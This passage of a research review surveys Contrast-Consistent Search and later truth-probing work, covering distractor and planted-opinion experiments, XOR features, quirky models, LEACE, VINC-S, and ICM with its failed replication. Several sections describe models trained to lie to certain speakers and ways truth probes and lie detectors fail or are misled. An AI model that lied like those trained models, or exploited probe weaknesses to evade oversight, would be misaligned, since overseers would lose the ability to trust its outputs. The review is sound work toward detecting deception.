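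The first experiment tested whether the method would pick up a distractor feature, a property unrelated to truth, instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues split the reviews at random into two equal groups. They added the word "Banana" to the end of both halves of each contrast pair in one group, and "Shed" in the other. The added word carries no information about the review, so a method that detects truth should ignore it.

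On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified the unmodified reviews accurately. When the extra words were added, their accuracy fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes varied, but a substantial number predicted the word with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained information about sentiment. A probe trained with labels still did well, although its accuracy was reported on its own training data, which overstates how good it is. A plot of the activations is more convincing, because positive and negative reviews still form visible groups, though less distinct than the groups for "Banana" and "Shed".

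The distraction didn't always work. On DBpedia, PCA and k-means found the correct topic in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the distracting word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the distraction than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes also learned the word. These exceptions fit the claim that the methods find the most prominent feature, since training and subject matter can make the correct answer more prominent than the distracting word.

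Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection that real data doesn't end in "Banana", but they argue that real datasets can contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as some questions starting with "What" and others with "Why". A natural example later appeared in COPA, where nobody had planted the difference between pleasant and unpleasant events. Canavan and colleagues list such features among the main challenges for unsupervised elicitation.

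### Planting an opinion

The second experiment is closer to the safety problem. Each prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review, states that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, and ends with the speaker's own verdict. Alice's opinion is chosen at random, regardless of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS probes agreed with each other. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the effect was clear in T5-FLAN-XXL only after about five.

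This looks like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues had warned about, a reporter that gives a person's view instead of the facts. A footnote in the paper gives a simpler explanation that fits the results equally well. Alice's verdict and the speaker's verdict each contain the word "positive" or "negative", and the methods may have detected only whether the two words match. The methods would still have failed to find the truth, but the model wouldn't need to represent anybody's beliefs.

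The third experiment avoids the matching words by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task is to choose between two possible topics for a text, and half of the texts are about companies. The prompt shows Alice answering three examples before presenting a new text. She gets the non-company example right but deliberately gets both company examples wrong, which the prompt attributes to her dislike of capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for company texts but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the correct answer.

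The results differed on the other models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, CCS remained accurate throughout. On T5-11B, it seems to have learned only whether a text was about a company, even when Alice answered everything correctly.

"The truth" is ambiguous in this experiment because each contrast pair completes a sentence reporting which choice Alice picks. If Alice always picks the wrong topic for companies, the version with the wrong topic is an accurate report of what she does. A probe that follows Alice could therefore be detecting a true statement about her rather than her false statement about the text. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS finds falsehoods. The result still illustrates the underlying problem, because the CCS loss does not distinguish between the two readings, and probes that differed only in their starting weights settled on different ones.

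### Prompt wording, agreement and a failed experiment

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt's wording without planting a distracting feature. They asked Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt with one that included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and with one that presented the same instructions as given to a Professor Smith. TruthfulQA's creators had written the instructions. The unsupervised methods did worse with the plain prompt, especially PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly near chance.

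Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't be affected by an instruction to read questions literally. This argument is less convincing than the "Banana" result, because an instruction to avoid myths might change what the model computes about a question, in which case even a perfect detector would give different answers. Even so, the researchers could tell that the plain prompt was worse only because they had the correct answers, which in practice someone using CCS on questions beyond human knowledge would not have.

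In the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. Two unrelated methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency rule does little. But any two methods that tend to get the same questions wrong will agree more often than unrelated ones, so this result adds only modest evidence to the PCA scores that Burns and colleagues had already published.

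Another experiment failed, and Farquhar and colleagues described it in the companion post rather than the paper. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs, and looked for cases where CCS picked up those beliefs. The resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. They listed possible reasons, including a bug in their code, a model too weak to detect the pattern, a failure to generalise from training to test data, and a false hypothesis.

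They still thought the hypothesis was probably right. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. If so, there would be far more candidates than the handful Burns planned to check. The hypothesis is plausible, but their most direct test of it without a character like Alice in the prompt did not support it. They said they would substantially change their minds if someone showed that models encode their own knowledge differently from the beliefs of others.

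### Negated statements

Two philosophers had tested CCS six months earlier using a distractor that was already in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They worked with a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and began with probes trained on labelled statements, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. Each probe learned from statements on several topics, such as animals and cities, and then faced a topic it hadn't seen. The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers of the model:

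| Topic tested | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The broader training included both the plain versions of the test statements and labelled negations from the other topic. The probes still did only slightly better than chance.

The accuracies below 50% suggest that the probes often judged a negated statement as if the "not" were missing. A probe that ignored the word would be right about 18% of the time on scientific facts, since it would be wrong about the negation of every statement it had judged correctly. These probes were right about 40% of the time, so the negation affected them, but too little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that accompanies truth in the training data. They doubted that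 more labels would fully solve the problem, because people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements also tend to be commonly believed and to appear in textbooks.

For CCS, they used each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs reported in detail, but their accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the average output was at least 0.97 for plain statements and below 0.04 for negated ones. The probes had learned to recognise negation, which normalisation is supposed to prevent.

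These figures don't quite test the original method, because the probes behind them had a hidden layer of 100 units, while Burns and colleagues used linear ones. Subtracting the averages hides much less from a probe that can combine activations in nonlinear ways. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with other set-ups and accept that a better form of normalisation probably exists.

Their main objection would apply even with perfect normalisation. If most people believe a claim, they disbelieve its negation, so a probe for popular belief can satisfy the CCS loss as well as a probe for truth. They also apply this argument to the property "true and commonly believed", where it works less well. When a true claim is not widely believed, neither the claim nor its negation has this property, so a probe for the property would output 0 for both, which breaks the consistency rule. The rule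 therefore excludes some properties that resemble truth, but not popular belief, which is the one a method for finding what people don't know most needs to exclude.

More recent work on lie detection has run into a related difficulty. *Did you lie* tested detectors on 13 models trained to say things they apparently don't believe. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

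### How a linear probe can learn "Banana"

Sam Marks, a researcher who had studied how models represent truth, found the "Banana" result hard to believe and explained why in the comments under the companion post. Both halves of a contrast pair end with the same added word, so a probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed" would give p⁺ = p⁻ = 1 on a "Banana" pair. Its consistency term would be (1 − 0)² = 1, the worst possible value. Training to reduce the CCS loss should steer the probe away from this solution.

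Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe learns a combination of the added word and the label. The combination is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present:

| End of the text | "Banana" present | "Positive" present | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

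Within each pair, the XOR takes opposite values for the two halves, so the probe satisfies the consistency rule perfectly and the loss is zero. For a "Banana" pair, p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so the probe's answer is (0 + 0) / 2 = 0. For a "Shed" pair, the answer is 1. The probe therefore sorts the reviews by the added word. It is the probe from Theorem 1, with h as the choice of word.

Normalisation doesn't remove the XOR. The XOR is 1 for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" texts, so its average is the same in both groups, and subtracting the averages leaves the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" pairs intact. A stricter normalisation that deleted all XORs would also delete truth, which is what CCS is meant to find. In these datasets, a text is true if its label matches the review's sentiment, so truth is itself the same kind of combination.

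Shah's answer requires the model to have already computed the XOR and represented it along its own direction in the activations, because a linear probe can't compute an XOR from two separate activations a and b. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c, the probe's score is c when both features are absent and w₁ + w₂ + c when both are present. Both scores would have to be negative, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, would be negative too. When only one feature is present, the score is w₁ + c or w₂ + c. Both of these would have to be positive, but they also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no choice of weights and constant can produce the XOR.

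### Do models encode XORs of unrelated features?

Shah said the team's unpublished plots showed such a direction. He suspected that models often compute XORs because they are useful for later steps, though he didn't claim that this holds for every pair of features. Marks thought the idea was absurd and ran experiments to disprove it, but Marks (2024) reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that Shah had been right.

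Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's activations to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), a property with no obvious use to a language model. The probes were perfect or nearly perfect, as they were for every other XOR Marks tried. Marks also normalised the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS would, by subtracting each group's average activation from that group. Linear probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". Shah's explanation of the "Banana" result requires both of these to be true.

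By this point, the question concerned linear probes trained with labels as well as CCS. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements that start with "Alice:". In that data, the feature "true" and the XOR of "true" and "Bob" are identical, so training favors neither and the probe will rely on both. On statements that start with "Bob:", the two features have opposite values. If the model encoded them equally strongly, they would cancel out and the probe would do no better than chance.

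Marks found that a probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, so features and their XORs can't be equally strong. The plots also showed a difference in strength. "Not" and "Alice" corresponded to the first and third largest sources of variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Probes trained on unnegated statements did much worse on negated ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann had found with their labelled probes. XORs are one possible explanation for that failure, but Marks's experiment doesn't establish it.

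The effect also seems less general than Marks's results suggested. An OR, which is 1 when at least one feature is present, differs from an XOR in only one of the four cases. A linear probe can compute an OR, so it can score 75% on an XOR that the model doesn't encode. When a commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model with product reviews, the XOR probes reached only 75%. Others found that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. Marks's own probes also failed to beat 75% on a copy of Llama with shuffled weights, which suggests that the XORs come from something the model learns in training.

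Commenters proposed several explanations, including interference, in which a model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to detect the XOR even though the model never computed the XOR for any purpose. Roger ran a quick experiment on small random networks and found that XORs appeared by accident only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

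Later theoretical work bears on these explanations. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer network with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable, provided that only a few features are present at a time. If the features themselves are also readable, their XOR is too, because

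a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

When both features are present, for example, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The proof shows that a network can make XORs readable without learning to do so. This seems to conflict with Marks's result for the shuffled Llama, but that model may not meet the theorem's conditions.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, addressed Marks's puzzle using a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. A linear probe could read both single inputs and XORs from the network's neurons, but it needed larger weights for the XORs. In the worked example, the largest weight is about 13.3 for an XOR and 4 for a single input. Standard probe training penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either will usually favour the single input. Whether or not CCS works, this would explain how XORs can be present in a model while linear probes still generalise.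 However, the preference can reverse under some settings, and the network is far simpler than a language model, so this is a possible but unconfirmed explanation of what Marks saw in Llama.

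## Tracing later use: the methods, baselines and test sets that remained

After their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. They were 70% confident of the same for consistency-based unsupervised methods in general. If they are right, the case for CCS as a productive error depends on what people made while extending or checking it.

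Each of these products supports the thesis only if someone still uses it and it exists because of CCS. The second condition is harder to establish. During 2023, some of the same people worked on CCS, on truth probes and on removing concepts from activations, so a product can look like an offshoot of CCS when it only has authors in common with it.

### Quirky models

To test whether a probe reveals hidden knowledge, researchers need a model that encodes one answer and outputs another. The "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues trained serve this purpose because they answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" but make errors when it contains "Bob". For instance, a model might add correctly for Alice but get the first digit of every sum wrong for Bob. The collection includes 12 datasets and 96 models. Because the researchers chose the errors, they have both the true answer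 and Bob's answer to every question.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on labelled examples in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. In a harder version, they trained on easy questions and tested on difficult ones, which stood in for questions that people can't answer. They measured how much of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts a probe could recover. For example, if a model's own answers score 0.9 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, a probe that scores 0.6 in Bob's contexts has recovered half the gap. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

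That probe used labels, but it also used contrast pairs, so Burns and colleagues' way of arranging the data was useful even without their loss function. CCS itself was much less reliable, and its score fell from 0.54 to 0.15 when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on all the data. A method that picks up whatever stands out could easily fail like this, since in Bob's contexts it can find his answers as well as the truth.

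The quirky models drew partly on CCS. EleutherAI's project page on latent knowledge says that the group was building on CCS, and the quirky-models paper credits Roger's earlier re-analysis for its random-probe baseline. The models can't have been a response to the best-known critique of CCS, by Farquhar and colleagues, because Mallen and colleagues created their code repository on 22 September 2023 and posted their paper in December, shortly before the critique was posted. Christiano and colleagues had described the underlying problem in 2021, so someone might well have built a similar test set without CCS.

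Later use of the quirky models is modest. EleutherAI scored one of its own methods on them, and a 2025 workshop paper by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, listed in the ML Anthology bibliography, applies anomaly detection to them. Nora Belrose also co-wrote the original paper, so this isn't independent adoption. More recent studies, including Cywiński and colleagues' work on secret knowledge, also train models to have a known gap between their knowledge and their outputs, but the resemblance doesn't show that they got the idea from the quirky models.

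### Difference-in-means probes

A difference-in-means probe is about the simplest truth probe possible. It uses the direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one:

δ = (average h over true statements) − (average h over false statements)

The probe scores a new statement by computing δ · h, where h is the statement's activation vector and δ is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones. If true statements average (3, 1) on two activations and false ones average (1, 1), then δ is (2, 0) and the score depends only on the first activation. Because δ is computed directly from the averages, the probe needs no step-by-step training or random starting point.

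Sam Marks and Max Tegmark used this kind of probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and EleutherAI cites their paper and three others from the same year as evidence that the direction generalises well. The probe is still one of the standard options. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared how well it and two other linear probes transferred between kinds of truth, then chose logistic regression, the ordinary trained probe.

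Statisticians were comparing the averages of two groups long before anyone probed a language model, so CCS shouldn't get credit for this method. The method also needs labels, and CCS was attractive because it didn't need them.

### LEACE

Concept erasure removes a chosen property from a model's activations while changing the rest as little as possible. Researchers use it to stop a classifier from relying on gender, for example, or to see how a model behaves without a concept. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced an eraser that provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept. The eraser is closed-form, meaning a formula gives the edit directly, without training.

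The method depends on the same difference in averages. Let z be 1 for texts that have the concept and 0 for the rest, and let p be the share of texts that have it. EleutherAI proves in a companion post that

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p) δ

The covariance on the left measures how far the activations rise and fall with the concept. It is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average, and then no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. LEACE gets there with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

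h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

The formula works from right to left. It first subtracts the overall average μ to centre the activations. W then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the direction correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Finally, the formula subtracts the result from h. For a yes-no concept, this removes one direction out of thousands.

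EleutherAI's post also gives a version for when the researcher knows z for every text. With equal groups, it adds δ/2 to the activations of each text without the concept and subtracts δ/2 from those of each text with it. Suppose a single activation averages 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. This version moves true statements down by 1 and false ones up by 1, so both groups average 2 and keep their internal variation. Plain LEACE doesn't use the labels when it edits a text, so with only one activation it has to set every value to 2. But because the labelled version's edit depends on z, it can leave traces of z, and networks trained from scratch on the edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

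The theorem also changes how to read one result from the CCS debate. When Roger removed the direction δ, probe accuracy dropped to about 50%, which Burns took as a sign of a single truth-like feature. But removing δ always makes the average activations for true and false statements equal. For example, if two activations each carry an independent, noisy signal of truth of equal strength, δ points along their sum. Removing it leaves their difference, which has the same average for true and false statements. The drop to 50% was therefore to be expected whether one feature tracks truth or many do. The theorem doesn't affect Burns's other argument, that accurate probes must mostly agree with each other.

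LEACE is the most widely used product considered here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as its main method for erasing attributes, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) recovers LEACE's guarantee as a special case of a more general theory. Ying and colleagues use it to study truth directions. LEACE also serves as a baseline. In d_model's *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents*, AI agents invented erasers that hide concepts from nonlinear probes better than LEACE does, with edits that are just as precise.

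*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even for linear scores, equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every false statement scores 0, while three quarters of true statements score −1 and the rest score 3. Both groups average 0, yet a false statement scores higher than a true one 75% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.25.

It is plausible but unproven that CCS influenced LEACE. CCS needs to erase the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, and its normalisation sometimes fails to do so. Belrose was also involved in the CCS debate that spring and had suggested Roger's procedure for finding many probes. But *LEACE* gives fairness and interpretability as its motives, and its 44 references don't include Burns and colleagues' paper. Concept erasure was already an established topic, and Shauli Ravfogel, a co-author of *LEACE*, had published an earlier method in 2020. The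 documented influence is in the other direction, as EleutherAI used LEACE to try to improve CCS.

### VINC-S and its negative result

That attempt began in spring 2023 and produced VINC-S, whose name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. EleutherAI started from the PCA method in the original CCS paper and added two further criteria. VINC-S looks for the direction w, of length 1, with the highest value of

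wᵀ(αA₁ + βA₂ + γA₃ + σA₄)w

Each A is a table of numbers computed from the activations, and the four Greek letters set how much each criterion counts:

- A₁ (variance) favours directions along which statements get widely spread scores.
- A₂ (invariance) favours directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score.
- A₃ (negative covariance) favours opposite scores for the two halves of a contrast pair. This is the counterpart of the consistency rule in CCS.
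- A₄ (supervision) favours directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one, using whatever labels are available.

The best w is an eigenvector of the combined table. Standard software can compute it without the sensitivity to random starting weights that CCS has. Before fitting, the team used LEACE to erase linear information about which half of its pair each text was and which paraphrase it was.

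The formula also makes comparisons easy, since simpler methods are special cases of it. Supervision alone gives the difference-in-means probe, and equal weights on variance and negative covariance give the PCA method. The team tried many settings on the quirky models, with training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, with the paraphrases in a standard format, the scores were:

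| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.63 |
| PCA method | 0.611 |

The best settings all used variance and left out negation consistency, which hurt performance when the team looked at all layers. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. The margin over difference in means is under 0.02, and the team chose the winning settings on the same benchmark it used to compare the methods, which can only make those settings look better. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful and said it was publishing for transparency.

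The low scores may also understate what the method could do elsewhere, because the probes read activations at the answer, whereas the quirky models had learned their behaviour at the end of the prompt, before any answer.

The negative result is still informative. The team had suspected that variance was useless because there was no principled reason to want it, and saw consistency as a defining property of truth. The experiments suggested the opposite. Schouten and Bloem later reached much the same conclusion for CCS itself, using a different model and approach. Anyone planning another method based on negation now has two reasons to test separately whether negation helps.

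### Cluster normalisation and the software library

Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation in 2024 to fix the "Banana" problem. The method sorts the contrast pairs into groups with similar activations, without using labels, and then normalises each group separately instead of the whole dataset.

The XOR of "Banana" and "positive", which survives ordinary normalisation, shows why this can work. Within a group that contains only "Banana" pairs, the XOR is 0 for every positive text and 1 for every negative one, so subtracting the group averages removes it by turning all of these values into 0. Truth survives because some reviews in the group are positive and others negative, so each half of the pair is true for some reviews and false for others.

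This repair works only if the sorting step finds the distractor. Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that it also doesn't separate what a model knows from what a character in the prompt believes. It therefore makes CCS more accurate on some datasets but doesn't solve the main safety problem.

EleutherAI also released its code for CCS and similar methods as a Python package called elk. As of June 2024, the last release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was dated 20 July 2023. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), published in a journal on 21 October 2025, describes what looks like a successor. The package runs the original CCS, a faster version of it, and VINC, the predecessor of VINC-S. It also trains probes with labels on the same data as an upper bound, so users get an important comparison by default. Roger is a co-author of the paper.

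The journal received the *CCS-Lib* paper in December 2023, so its 2025 publication date is a poor sign of continuing interest. The paper cites cluster normalisation, but Laurito is lead author of both papers, so this is another case of a group citing its own work. A shared library can save other people weeks of programming, but there is little evidence so far that this one has. It is also less useful if fewer people want to run CCS.

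### Testing truth probes in 2026

Current tests of probes are harder than the original CCS experiments. Ying and colleagues present their work as a way to reconcile papers reporting that truth directions generalise widely, including the CCS paper, with papers reporting that they don't, including Levinstein and Herrmann. Here the CCS literature has a documented influence on the question, though labelled probing contributed just as much.

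Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Most sets have about 1,200 statements. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked on the others. They then added two kinds of lying in which the truth differs from what the user expects. For the first, they asked the model science and maths questions, asked again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer, and collected cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. For the second, they asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie. Probes trained on the ordinary statements got an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two kinds.

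A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no general truth direction, because a probe trained on narrow data may have missed it. But the joint probe had labelled examples of both kinds of lying, and someone who wants to detect a new kind of lie won't have labelled examples of it.

Ying and colleagues also used erasure to map what the probes shared. They repeatedly trained a probe on all kinds of truth, removed its direction, and trained another, which is close to the procedure Roger had used with CCS. The first five directions were accurate on every kind. They then used LEACE to erase truth in some domains, checked which probes still worked in others, and found directions that only certain domains share. But pushing the model's activations along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, while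 domain-specific directions improved them. The model may not use the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

A second study examines the training data rather than the probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite to a rival:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
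|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the last two columns are identical. A probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether the researcher means to detect the truth or the answer the game calls for, so the training data can't determine which of the two its score represents. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival rows, the two columns are opposites, so on those rows the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the called-for answer must add up to 1.

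Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies got an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on allies and rivals together got 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, although someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

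Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. For one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained on another wording and reused unchanged scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both scored perfectly on allies, so testing only on allies would not have revealed the difference.

These numbers come from an artificial set-up. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. It also had about twice as much training data as the ally-only probe, and true labels for the contexts in which the model lies. People don't have those labels in the case that motivates the research. The reversal isn't inevitable, since ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

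The quirky models have the same ambiguity, because truth and the model's trained answer coincide in Alice's contexts. Mallen and colleagues' probes mostly tracked truth, especially in the middle layers. Jayabahu's results fit this, as the ally-only probes that failed at the last layer of the main models had reached 1.000 at earlier layers. Evaluations modelled on Alice and Bob should therefore report results from several layers, because a low score at the last one is weak evidence about what the model has kept.

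Tracing this lesson to CCS would be a stretch, because Christiano and colleagues had made the general point in 2021 with their direct translator and human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of it for the CCS loss, and Jayabahu demonstrates another for probes with labels.

### Checks and extensions compared

The table adds the random-probe baseline and the distractor tests to the products above. "Documented" means that the authors or the work's content establish the link to CCS.

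| Product | Check or extension | Debt to CCS | Use in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-probe baseline | Check | Documented | Canavan and colleagues report it |
| Distractor tests | Check | Documented | Canavan and colleagues study the same weakness |
| Quirky models | Check | Documented in part | One workshop paper with a shared author |
| VINC and VINC-S | Extension | Documented | VINC is the default method in CCS-Lib |
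| Cluster normalisation | Extension, prompted by a check | Documented | Cited by its own lead author |
| elk and CCS-Lib | Extension | Documented | Published in 2025, with little sign of outside use |
| LEACE | Neither, on current evidence | Unproven | Several papers by different groups |
| Difference-in-means probes | Neither | Unproven | One of three probe types Ying and colleagues compared |

Of the work that clearly drew on CCS, the parts other researchers took up came from checks, while the extensions were mostly used only by the people who made them. This is unsurprising because an improved version of CCS is valuable only if CCS is worth improving, whereas a random probe or a planted distractor can test any method meant to find truth without labels. The most useful result from VINC-S, its finding about negation consistency, also came from the part of the project that worked as a check.

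This pattern rests on only eight products, some of them debatably classified, so it needs checking in other cases before it can be called a result. It also depends heavily on LEACE. If the trouble with normalising contrast pairs turned out to have prompted that work, the most successful product in the table would be classed with the extensions, and the comparison would reverse.

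## Replication and stress tests: a second round in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues revived the idea that consistency could reveal truth without labels. Their paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM). Its coauthors included Collin Burns and Sam Marks, who had studied the XOR puzzle. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues' critique of CCS and presents ICM as an answer to it. Given this background, the team should have known the lessons of the CCS episode better than most.

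### Labels that predict one another

CCS reads a model's activations, whereas ICM uses only the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. It starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant. Given a set of questions with proposed answers, ICM searches for the "True" and "False" labels with the highest value of

score = α × P − I

P measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the model assigns a probability to that example's label, given all the other examples and their labels. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. With four examples, P is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 if each label gets a probability of 0.9, and −2.77 if each gets 0.5. A high P suggests that the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises.

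Labels can satisfy that rule trivially, because if every label is "True", each one is easy to predict from the rest. The term I therefore counts contradictions, such as two "True" labels for solutions to the same maths problem that reach different answers. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms and starts at 50. At that value, even though the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, a contradiction lowers the score no more than reducing one label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.86 would. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

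Trying every possible labelling would take far too long. ICM instead labels a few examples at random, usually eight, and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
2. Repair any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

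Early in the search, ICM can therefore accept changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from a bad start. The finished labels serve as examples in a prompt or as training data.

### The reported results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA, on GSM8K (judging whether a solution to a school maths problem is right) and on Alpaca (judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless). They used Llama 3.1 models and fine-tuned them on the labels. The last column shows the same training with correct labels for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and with one human judgement per example for Alpaca:

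| Task | Asked directly (%) | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Labels from people or the benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | about 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | about 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators scored 60%. This was the paper's closest example of a superhuman task.

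Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons between replies, and a model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies during training. It got 75.0% on a standard test, against 72.2% for a reward model trained with Anthropic's human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. Both were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons against the human-supervised assistant. When the team trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, on 5,000 comparisons, human labels did better than ICM's on average.

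The team did several checks that the CCS paper lacked. They thought the results looked "too good to be true", so they re-ran the method on a file with the labels removed, and a co-author reproduced the findings with separate code. Removing the consistency rule made only a moderate difference on TruthfulQA, but the rule was essential on Alpaca. When they replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the model did much worse. They also built a task on which ICM should fail, where the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing about the task makes that preference stand out to the model.

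The sun poems show that ICM can't find a concept that doesn't stand out. Wen and colleagues didn't test what happens when truth does stand out but something else stands out more, which was the problem in the "Banana" experiment. They also didn't check how a model would do with random labels in its prompt, or with labels from a few rounds of its own guesses.

### A failed replication and some cheap baselines

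On 23 January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues posted *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, which filled the second gap. Fabien Roger, who had introduced the random-probe baseline for CCS, was a co-author. The team first tried to reproduce ICM with the official code and with settings its authors confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, below chance, before ICM had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told the team of similar problems.

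Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak would have given a respectable result. But a researcher can only see the peak by checking the labels against correct answers, and ICM is meant for cases where nobody has those.

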